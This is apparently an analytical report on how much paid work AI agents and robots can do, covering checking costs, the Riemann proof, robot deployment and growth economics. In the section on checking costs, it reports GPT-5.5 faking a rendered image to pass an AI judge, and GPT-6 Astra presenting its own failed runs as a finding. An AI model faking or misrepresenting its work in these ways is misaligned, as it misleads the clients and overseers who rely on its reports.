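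Even the value estimates may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave lower figures than any other group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Based on the trials and the survey, the most plausible estimate for late 2025 is a real but modest gain. This evidence can't establish how much the far more capable agents of late 2026 help, and the developers' refusals will make that harder to measure.

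### Reliability and the cost of checking

Many jobs consist of steps that all have to go right. If each step succeeds with probability q and failures are independent, a job of n steps succeeds with probability qⁿ. For 20 steps at 95% each, that is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so an AI that looks dependable at every step fails at nearly two-thirds of the jobs. To complete 90% of them, it would need to succeed at 99.5% of the steps.

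Catching mistakes along the way makes a job much more likely to succeed. Suppose a check after each step catches four-fifths of the failures, and a second try succeeds 95% of the time. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 98.8%, and the whole job succeeds 79% of the time. If failures cluster on particular tasks, as GPT-5's did in METR's tests, more jobs will also finish without any mistakes than the simple formula predicts.

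Whether to delegate a job at all depends on the cost of checking it. Let H be the cost of having a person do the job, A the cost of the AI's attempt, C the cost of checking the result and p the chance that it is good enough. If a person has to start again after a failure, delegating costs A + C + (1 − p)H on average. This is less than H when

A + C < pH

In other words, the attempt and the check together must cost less than p times the human cost. The table shows this for an eight-hour job at $50 an hour (H = $400) and a $10 AI attempt.

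| Chance of success | Most that checking can cost | Checking time at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 | 36 minutes |
| 25% | $90 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 50% | $190 | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| 75% | $290 | 5 hours 48 minutes |
| 95% | $370 | 7 hours 24 minutes |

An AI that fails half the time can therefore be well worth using if someone can judge its work within an hour, but even a 95% success rate doesn't make an AI worth using if checking its work takes as long as doing the job.

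Clients paid about $600 on average for each project in the RLI, so at Fable 5's 15.8% success rate, the attempt and the check could together cost at most $95 for a client to break even. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, so a client who handed over every project and spent the full budget would lose money even before paying anyone to check the work. A client who knew which projects suited the AI could still save money, because if it succeeded on 60% of them, the limit would be $360.

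The inequality assumes that checking catches every failure. If the checker misses a share m of them and each one costs D, the condition becomes

A + C + (1 − p)m(D − H) < pH

If the checker misses one failure in five in the 95% row, and each missed failure costs $40,000, the new term is $396. That is more than the $380 on the right-hand side, even if the attempt and the check are free. This is why some work needs success rates far above 95%, although a fair comparison would also count the costly mistakes people make.

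Having AI do the checking would lower C, but at present it also raises m. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and calibrated it on older AI models, where it matched the human verdicts. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom that its crude 3D model could not have produced. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look at it to notice this, and agents are still weak at that.

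### What the Riemann proof implies for other work

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had worked on it with Claude. In Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes steering the approach until Claude got well ahead of him near the end. The first version was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

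After this, it is hard to argue that AI fails at office work because it can't reason well enough. The best mathematicians had failed for 167 years to settle the Riemann hypothesis, while a competent designer can draw an uncluttered chart in an afternoon. The more important difference between the two tasks is how much effort it takes to check the result.

If an attempt costs A to make and C to check, and works with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average and costs (A + C)/p. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and works one time in a hundred. With a free and reliable check, a success costs $1,000 on average. If a person has to check each attempt at a cost of $400, a success costs $41,000. Cheap checking also lets many agents work at once, because each can rely on the others' verified results. Newsbricks reports that Anthropic had 1,000 agents translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem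 into a form that a computer can check, and that they finished in 30 hours.

The same reasoning applies to some commercial software. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program in 14 hours for $251, a job that would take an engineer between two and 17 weeks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Even at $50 an hour, two weeks of an engineer's time costs $4,000, so the attempt would have been worthwhile with a one-in-fifteen chance of success. But the test checked the copy's output against the original program's, and most people who commission a program don't already own one that does the same thing.

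The Riemann proof therefore implies little about how often AI gets things right the first time, since a computer can discard any number of bad attempts before the public sees one that passed. It also implies little about how well AI can decide what to do. Mathematicians had agreed on the exact statement to prove long before anyone involved was born. A manager, a lawyer or a researcher often spends much of a project working out what the question is.

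When work is hard to check, mistakes can look like success. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Lean would have rejected a comparable error in a proof, but here a person had to understand the experiment well enough to notice it.

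The proof does justify expecting rapid progress wherever someone can build a check that is easy to run and hard to game. Firms have a strong incentive to build more of these checks, for example by writing thorough software tests or simulating a design before making it. How much paid work they can make checkable in this way is one of the largest uncertainties about how widely AI will affect the economy.

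### Two explanations for the gap

The pessimistic explanation is that tests overstate AI's economic reach because their makers choose tasks they can grade. A high score would then mainly show that AI can do gradable work, and the rest of a job would be harder to automate than it looks. Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them. *How close is AI to taking my job?* gives the example of preparing questions for a podcast. If AI learns to write better questions than the host, the host still has to understand the answers and ask good follow-ups, and those skills then limit the quality of the show.

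The optimistic explanation is that tests understate how much work AI can do because they give it work organised for people. Firms have barely begun to rearrange tasks so that AI gets the context it needs and someone catches its mistakes early. Anthropic reports that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. This is a customer's account relayed by the seller, and it concerns software, where work is relatively easy to check. Still, it suggests that some of the most valuable uses are jobs that nobody would have attempted before. Freelance clients may also be starting to adjust. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in projects that involve AI.

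The pessimistic explanation currently seems better for work that depends on taste or context. In the RLI and Epoch's office tests, the models had good tools and people judged the results, but most of the work still fell short. Reorganizing an office would not by itself stop an AI from mistaking its own error for a discovery. The optimistic explanation is more plausible in software, because firms can divide the work and test each piece.

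Two kinds of result could change this assessment. If scores on automatically graded tests kept rising for another year while the RLI's automation rate stayed near 20%, that would be evidence that tests overstate how much paid work AI can do. To find out whether tests understate it, researchers could give many teams the same AI model, choose half of them at random to redesign their work around it, and measure how much acceptable work each team produces. If the redesigned teams' lead grew steadily over a year with no change of model, the old way of working must have been limiting what the AI could do. METR's trials could not detect this, because people can't reorganise their work around a tool they aren't allowed to use on half of their tasks.

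## Robots and physical work

Freelance design, office tasks and programming happen on a computer. Much other paid work is physical, such as lifting, cleaning, assembling, repairing or caring for people, and AI can do it only by controlling a machine. If such work stays slow or costly, it could limit growth in the rest of the economy. Robots have improved quickly in the past few years, largely because their developers adopted the methods behind modern chatbots.

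### How a robot learns a task

Leading developers now start from a robot foundation model, a large neural network that they first train on broad data and later adapt to particular jobs. One common kind is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" and puts out movements for the robot's arms. Developers typically build one in three steps:

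1. They take a model that has already learned from text and images, so it can recognise a teapot and associate it with water.
2. They train it on recordings of robots doing many different tasks. A person often makes these recordings by teleoperation, which means steering the robot by remote control. The model learns to produce the movement the person made when the cameras showed a similar scene.
3. They fine-tune it on the task they want. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says this usually takes hundreds of further demonstrations.

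*Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), describes two other approaches. The company 1X derives robot movements from a model that generates video, while Skild AI trains in simulation on many different robot bodies. All these approaches are bets that broad training works better than training from scratch on each task. The Toyota Research Institute tested this in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, and its pretrained model matched or beat models trained for a single task on nearly every task. Pretrained language models also began to match or beat single-task models in the last decade.

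### Why handling objects is harder than running

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's world record. The fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds, according to Understanding AI (2026). Scientific American reported that most of the 2026 sprinters crashed into the padded wall at the end of the track and one caught fire.

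Running and dancing are easier for a robot than handling objects because it has to predict little besides its own body. Brian Machado, who runs the start-up Bracket Bot, says "the floor doesn't do anything." A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently when a hand closes on them, and no simple model covers all three. Handling objects also leaves much less room for error, since being 10 centimetres off is harmless when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. The robotics professor Jonathan Roberts thinks the hardest part is noticing that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next.

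People rely heavily on touch for this, and touch sensors are still expensive, delicate and much less advanced than cameras. Robots from the start-up Physical Intelligence have no force sensors. They infer force from wrist-camera images of how the rubber fingers and the object deform. Holson had expected this to fail on fine work such as turning a key, but it succeeded.

The internet also contains little of the knowledge that robots need. People write a lot about mathematics and law, but nobody posts detailed instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, as Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa.

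### Transfer as the main bottleneck

Transfer is a robot's ability to handle objects, places or tasks it was not trained on. Rivière and Denain consider the lack of transfer the main obstacle to useful robots and advise readers to assume that a demonstrated skill does not transfer unless the demonstration shows otherwise.

The reason is partly economic. With enough effort, a company can usually get a robot to do one fixed task, but conventional automation already handles most of the tasks where that effort pays off. Robots that learn are useful for work that varies too much for a programmed arm, but at present they can't handle much variation either. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes of medicine off a shelf, at about 40 seconds each. Galbot had to retrain it for every new product, though the company said this took only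 five minutes.

Holson estimates that each step towards generality, such as a different table, different lighting or a different sock, takes about ten times as much data. If a task needs nine hours of demonstrations in one setting, two such steps would bring the total to 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time teleoperation.

Robots already transfer what they have learned to some kinds of new situations much better than to others. Pete Florence, who runs the start-up Generalist, says his company has basically solved the problem of handling new backgrounds. He is less sure that a robot trained to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip could manage one with buckles. Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from about 104 homes, and in unfamiliar homes it performed almost as well as a model trained in those homes. This is good evidence that variety in the training data produces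 transfer, at least for tidying.

### Epoch AI's assessment of 14 tasks

Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks on a five-stage scale in February 2026. For each task, they judged the best robot of any shape, excluding machines that follow a script or a remote operator.

| Stage | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
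| Significant limits in lab | Some skills work, under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects precisely; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sort packages; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the job in a limited area or role | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
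| Production deployment | Commercial use has proved its value | Pick and place varied items; navigate underwater |

Robots do best where mistakes matter little or where the owner controls the surroundings. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, but it works in an area without people and signals for help when it gets stuck. The best furniture-building robot positioned only one type of plank, while a human put in all the screws.

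Robots typically took 3 to 10 times as long as people, and even longer on some tasks. Physical Intelligence's robot took about 20 times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

The ratings depend on how broadly Epoch defined each task, so companies may still earn money from a narrower version of a task with a low rating. Robots from the start-up DYNA Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed inspection. Epoch still rated laundry "validated in lab" because no company had deployed a robot for the full range of ordinary clothes. The battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability, but wiring the inside of a PC is rated two stages short of a pilot.

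### Holson's household challenges

In September 2025 Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of 15 household tasks for robots, with bronze, silver and gold medals. He argued that every task would require researchers to advance the state of the art, and he expected the hardest to take a year or more.

Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of the tasks within about three months. Its robot went through a self-closing door, turned a sock inside out, used a key and made a peanut butter sandwich. It completed 10 tasks, or 11 counting an orange that it peeled with a tool, which broke the rules. For most tasks, the company collected under nine hours of new data.

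The robot succeeded in only 52% of attempts on average and completed 72% of the steps. It took four to ten times as long as a person on nearly all the tasks. At a 52% success rate, the chance of completing three such chores in a row is 14%. The company says it did not try to get the highest possible success rate, so these figures probably understate what its methods could do. For comparison, the company gave the same demonstrations to a model that had learned from text and images but not from robots. That model never succeeded and completed only 9% of the steps, so broad robot training accounted for most of the result.

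Other companies have since filled some of the gaps. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that in April a Chinese company's robot peeled an orange with its hands alone, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with a tool.

In January 2026 Holson set 15 harder tasks. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* asks robots to catch a thrown egg, hammer in a nail, put a cover on a duvet and carry a coffee table through a door with a person. A robot may take ten times as long as a human, which allows it 46 minutes for the duvet. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of the 15. An unclaimed medal is only weak evidence that robots can't do a task, because companies may have higher priorities than filming it in one take. But companies rushed to claim medals for the first set, so the second is probably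 much harder for their robots.

Two widely quoted test scores show a similar gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the best success rate at 89.4% on RLBench and 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K. RLBench consists mainly of short jobs for a single arm at a table, while BEHAVIOR-1K requires a robot to move around a house and handle many objects in sequence. Both tests take place in simulation, although *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) presents the BEHAVIOR-1K result as a failure rate for humanoids in the home.

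Task length alone could explain much of the difference between the two scores. If a robot succeeds at each step 89.4% of the time and can't recover from a failure, it completes a 19-step job about 12% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the two tests use different tasks and robots, but it suggests that better recovery from mistakes could raise the lower score quickly.

Tests on real robots are scarcer because somebody has to buy the hardware and reset the scene after every attempt. They can also be gamed, according to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*

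### Which robots are at work, and where

Non-humanoid robots do most robotic work, though humanoids get most of the attention. In 2025, companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, in addition to the industrial robots that factories installed (IFR, 2026).

Estimates of global humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives over 22,000. The research firm IDC counts close to 25,000, according to Sellers's *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (2026).

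| Count | First half of 2026 | What buyers use them for |
|---|---|---|
| TechNode | 19,100 | Over 70% industrial and commercial |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | Over 60% entertainment, research and data; about 19% service and guiding; 13% manufacturing; 5% logistics |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | About 70% research, education, exhibitions and government centres that collect robot training data |

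The totals differ by less than a third, but the descriptions of use seem to contradict each other. This may be because "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out to perform at events, which Counterpoint would class as entertainment. Counts also depend on how a humanoid is defined. IDC counted about 18,500 in 2025. The IFR's figure of 7,000 for that year is lower because it leaves out consumer, military and medical machines, according to Ekonomim's *Endüstriyel robotlara yoğun talep*.

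Counterpoint's breakdown of shipments implies that about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026. At the 2025 rate, factories would have installed about 75 times as many industrial robots in the same period. But the share of humanoids doing real work is rising. Research, performance and data collection fell from 83.8% of shipments in 2025 to 69% in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in IT Home's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%* (2026). Another 16,000 or more humanoids shipped in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Theme parks, shops and reception desks accounted for most of the growth, while factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

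About a dozen humanoids load parts into machines at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, with a success rate above 98%, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. They could not grip the parts steadily until they had done about 15,000 practice grasps. A humanoid takes 35 to 40 seconds to load each part, while a skilled person needs about 15 and a fixed robot arm can need as few as 10. Smaller factories may still prefer humanoids because their production lines change often and a fixed arm can't easily adapt.

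In a year the robots handled just over 60,000 parts. A skilled worker taking 15 seconds per part could have done that in about 250 hours, or a little over six working weeks. The project has shown that humanoids can work reliably on a real production line, but so far they have replaced very little labour.

American and European trials are similarly narrow. Figure's robots loaded over 90,000 metal parts in 11 months at a BMW plant before Figure retired them. Agility Robotics charges about $500,000 for a trial of its Digit robot, so its customers are mainly paying to find out what it can do. The consultancy Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in full production use in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028. Elon Musk is far more optimistic. Tesla has begun building its Optimus robot on a production line, and Musk said the company would need at least a year to reach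 20,000 a week. That rate, about a million a year, would exceed the roughly 750,000 that IDC expects from all makers in 2030.

### The economics of a slow robot

Rivière and Denain argue that a robot can make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day. At a quarter of human speed, it would do the equivalent of five hours of human work a day, less than one eight-hour shift. Over a seven-day week, that adds up to 35 hours, a little less than a full-time employee works. To match a daily eight-hour shift, the robot would need to work at 40% of human speed, which is about what ZhaoFeng's robots achieve.

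Whether the robot is worth buying depends on the cost of each hour of human work it replaces:

c = K / (sH) + aw / s

Here K is the robot's yearly cost, H is the hours it runs in a year, s is its speed relative to a person, a is the share of its running time that needs a person's attention, and w is that person's hourly wage.

The average humanoid robot sold for about $29,600 in early 2026, according to IDC. Understanding AI notes that a robot's price has historically been well under half the cost of deploying it, so this estimate assumes a total of $60,000 spread over three years, which makes K $20,000. The table assumes that the robot works at a quarter of human speed and that a worker earns $30 an hour.

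| Hours run per year | Human hours replaced | Cost per human hour, no attention | Cost with 5 minutes' attention per robot hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (20 hours a day, 350 days) | 1,750 | $11 | $21 |
| 3,500 | 875 | $23 | $33 |
| 1,000 | 250 | $80 | $90 |

The robot in the top row is clearly cheaper than a person. But at quarter speed it takes four hours to replace one human hour, so each minute of attention it needs per hour adds four minutes, or $2, to the cost of replacing that human hour. Above about nine minutes of attention per robot hour, the saving disappears even at 7,000 hours a year. Reliability affects the cost at least as much as speed does.

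The robot also has to run for about 4,000 hours a year to break even, assuming it needs five minutes of human attention per hour. ZhaoFeng's robots logged around 1,000 hours in their first year. That is under three hours a day if the figure is for each robot, and less if it is the total for the group.

Running for 20 hours a day also requires work that can wait. A robot can sort a pile of parcels overnight, but on a production line that passes it one part every 15 seconds, a robot at quarter speed would delay the whole line. Some hardware also can't run that long. Operators of Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, get 5 to 15 minutes of work before it needs ten minutes to cool down. Even with 15-minute stretches, it could work only about 14 hours a day, before subtracting time for charging.

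### Will robotics follow language models?

Optimists point out that robotics has adopted the approach that made language models improve so quickly, and that the results have already surprised experts. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

The most important recent development is robots learning a task from a single demonstration. Generalist announced on 20 August 2026 that its latest model could do this, and Skild AI soon made a similar claim for tasks of up to ten minutes. If the method works reliably in places the developers did not choose, it would remove much of the cost of setting up a robot for each new job. So far the evidence is the companies' own announcements.

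Progress in general-purpose AI might also speed up robotics. At present, better chatbots rarely lead to better robots, because robot models use small language models that already understand instructions well enough. Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that this could change once the best models can control robots themselves or greatly improve how developers train them. Forecasts based only on robotics trends would then underestimate future progress.

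Anthropic has tested an early version of this idea by having its models supervise a robot model and reject movements that look likely to fail. On average, the robot still does worse with supervision than without it, though only slightly worse with the best supervisors. On tasks the robot model can't do alone, the strongest supervisors already improve results.

Sceptics reply that language models had the internet to learn from, while robots have very little data. City News Service puts the world's usable supply at about 500,000 hours of real robot interaction, against tens of millions needed for a general model. This shortage looks solvable with money. If 5,000 robots each recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would produce ten million hours, and paying operators $20 an hour would cost $200 million. The four largest American technology companies planned to spend over 3,000 times as much on capital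 investment in 2026. Varied data would be harder to buy, because a million hours of the same factory task would teach a robot little about working in a kitchen.

Robots also struggle with long jobs. Physical Intelligence's most recent model can store up to 15 minutes of its past actions, which is too little for assembling kitchen cabinets. Some developers expect general-purpose AI to handle the planning, but workers often change a plan because of something they feel with their hands.

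Hardware and safety are harder obstacles because better AI does little to remove them. Some of Agility's robots once fell over whenever they crouched, because after thousands of steps a circuit board in the leg had begun to flex and disconnect a cable. A legged robot that loses power falls down and may injure someone, so Agility keeps its deployed robots in enclosures, and 1X will exclude families with young children from its first home trials. A wheeled base avoids most of the risk of falling but can't climb stairs, so the first widely useful general-purpose robots will probably have arms and wheels and work in buildings with flat floors.

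### What self-driving cars suggest about the timing

Self-driving cars are the best available test of forecasts based on impressive robot demonstrations. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led the Google project that became Waymo, said his team was committed to ensuring that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years. In 2016 Ford said it would mass-produce cars with no steering wheel in 2021. The same year, John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years and that car ownership would "go the way of the DVD" by 2025.

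All three forecasts failed. The cars in the demonstrations drove themselves, but the forecasters underestimated how long it would take to deal with rare situations, win over regulators and build a fleet. Waymo's cars were on public roads in 2009, but Holson could not buy a ride in one until 2024.

Waymo's growth shows that it was also wrong to conclude that the technology had failed. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It operates in 15 American cities and plans to add over a dozen more, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. Its cars crash less often than human drivers within the areas it serves.

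Waymo still has problems with cost and unusual situations. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half the miles its cars drive in California carry no passenger. In November 2026 the state barred the cars from its freeways after three of them entered a construction zone and another tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, according to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

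Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins compare robot manipulation today with self-driving in 2015. If manipulation takes as long to develop as self-driving has, general-purpose robots will reach something like Waymo's present position around 2037. Rodney Brooks has rarely seen a technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in under ten years. At that pace, the household skills demonstrated in late 2025 would appear in products around 2035. Holson's minimum of six years gives 2032. All three estimates come from roboticists who watched the same history, so they are not independent.

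Robots could take longer to develop than self-driving cars did. Driving mostly means avoiding contact with things, while a household robot has to touch nearly everything and needs hundreds of skills instead of one. But robot makers can start with much easier versions of the problem. A robotaxi has to cope with almost anything that happens on a city street before it can carry its first passenger without a safety driver, while a robot that folds only towels can earn money in an area fenced off from people. Robots may therefore take over many separate tasks in laundries and warehouses years before one can do a hotel cleaner's whole job.

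## From automated tasks to economic growth

Economists looking at much the same evidence about AI's abilities disagree widely about how much faster the economy will grow if AI and robots take over a large amount of paid work. The productivity researchers Haskel and Corrado cite estimates that AI will add between 0.12 and 3.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade. Others expect total growth to reach Davidson's threshold of 30% a year. Much of the disagreement comes from how they estimate the extra output from automating tasks.

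### Hulten's theorem

Most of the smaller estimates use a rule of thumb based on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly the affected tasks' share of all costs multiplied by the proportional saving on them. If reviewing contracts accounts for 1% of the economy's costs and AI makes it 30% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.3%. The rule is convenient because it doesn't require tracing how contract review affects every other industry. It holds when markets work well and the savings are small.

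Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied this rule to AI by multiplying four numbers:

TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share of exposed tasks worth automating × saving on labour costs × labour's share of costs

The formula includes the last number because AI saves labour costs but leaves a firm's other costs unchanged. Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula in *AI and Growth* and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both calculations.

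| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for nearly half the gap between the two results, profitability for a third, and the saving per task for about a sixth.

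The 20% exposure figure comes from rating individual tasks by whether a language model could greatly reduce the time they take. The 60% figure comes from a study that compared AI's abilities with those that jobs require. That study measured a share of work rather than of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the two are similar. That assumption is the weakest part of their estimate and has the largest effect on it.

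Their case is stronger on profitability. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which found that American firms would profit from automating only that share of exposed vision tasks at the prices of the time. Using it for a whole decade means assuming that AI won't get cheaper. In that study's projections, the share reaches about 50% after ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and about 80% if they halve every year.

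To estimate the saving per task, Acemoglu averaged a 40% gain in a writing experiment and a 14% gain in customer service. Aghion and Bunel added a study that found a 56% gain for programmers, which Acemoglu left out because its task was narrow. They also raised the customer-service figure to about 25%, because the gain grew after the first month. All three studies tested AI from 2023 or earlier. Today's agents save far more on some work, such as the bioinformatics program that Claude rebuilt for $251, but nobody has a good average across all exposed tasks.

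Aghion and Bunel's preferred estimate is that AI will add 0.68 percentage points a year to TFP growth, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24 based on the lowest and highest plausible values of each input. They also calculate that AI would add 1.3 points a year to productivity growth if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched that of digital technology in America around 2000. An OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, which also allows for likely adoption rates, puts the gain in TFP growth at 0.25 to 0.6 points.

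These are all temporary increases in growth. Once firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable, output is higher than it would have been, but growth returns to its earlier rate. A lasting increase would have to come from something else, such as faster research, which Aghion and Bunel explicitly leave out of their figures when it is automated. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes Acemoglu's paper for claiming to cover AI's whole economic effect while excluding the most important ways AI could affect the economy. That criticism is fair if a reader treats 0.66% as a forecast of everything AI will do, but it has less force against the paper's narrower result that modest savings on a small share of tasks add up to very little.

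The formula also can't produce a very large number, whatever its inputs. If AI could do every task and labour costs fell to zero, the formula would give a gain equal to labour's share of costs, which is about 57% over ten years, or 4.6% a year. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it fails badly for large ones. If AI did half of all work for free, the formula would give a gain of 50%. But half the workforce could then produce the old level of output, so the whole workforce could produce at least twice as much.

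### Weak links

How much more than twice depends on how easily one task can substitute for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, they buy more of the cheaper task but spend less on it in total, so a growing share of spending goes to the tasks that have not become cheaper, which are the weak links.

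A simple model shows how much they matter. Suppose labour is the only scarce input and workers can move freely between tasks. Let ωᵢ be task i's share of costs at the start and cᵢ its cost relative to the start, with wages held fixed. The cost of a unit of output, P, is then given by

P^(1 − σ) = Σ ωᵢ cᵢ^(1 − σ)

At the start every cᵢ is 1, the shares add up to 1, and so P is 1. If tasks with a combined cost share s become free, their terms disappear and P^(1 − σ) falls to 1 − s. Since labour is the only scarce input, output per worker rises in proportion as P falls. Output therefore rises by the factor

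(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0.5, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by four. Half of the workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. This doubles the labour available there, which would double output by itself. The automated tasks can also now be done in unlimited amounts, and because they can partly substitute for the scarce ones, output doubles again. If the displaced workers couldn't move, output would only double.

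| Share of tasks that become free | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.2) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 4 | 32 |
| 75% | 5.7 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 90% | 18 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 316 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

Automating the last tasks raises output the most. In the middle column, automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by 23%, while going from 80% to 90% quadruples it. An economy could therefore automate much of its work with fairly ordinary growth, then grow very quickly as it automates the last tasks.

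The results also depend heavily on σ, which economists don't know well. The value of 0.5 traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. If σ were 1 or more, the model would have no weak links, and making even a small share of tasks free would make output unlimited. That didn't happen when the cost of arithmetic fell almost to nothing, which is a good reason to think σ is below 1 for the economy as a whole.

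### What past automation suggests

*AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, applies the idea of weak links to AI. Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Jones concludes that growth can speed up a lot only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

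The same reasoning applies to software. It makes up roughly 2% of American GDP, so in the simple model, unlimited free software would make the country only 2% to 4% richer, depending on whether programmers found other useful work. This estimate leaves out software that lets machines take over more tasks, which would raise the automated share. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how large that effect will be.

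*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses American data since the 1950s to estimate how much automation has contributed to economic growth. They assume that the tasks firms newly automate are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. About half of past growth came from automation, according to Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave (*Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026).

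Jones and Tonetti find that switching a task from a worker to a machine does not in itself raise productivity, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do, by at least three percentage points a year in Jones and Tonetti's data. At three points, a newly automated task costs about a quarter less after ten years than it would if people still did it. AI has been getting cheaper much faster than that, so the gains may come sooner this time.

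Automation has been going on for two centuries, and American growth has stayed close to 2% a year for the past 150 years. Jones (2025) compares this to the Red Queen's race, in which one has to run faster and faster to stay in the same place. Some of AI's contribution may therefore be to keep growth from falling below 2%. Adding AI's effect to an assumed 2% would then overstate total growth, even if the estimate of that effect were correct.

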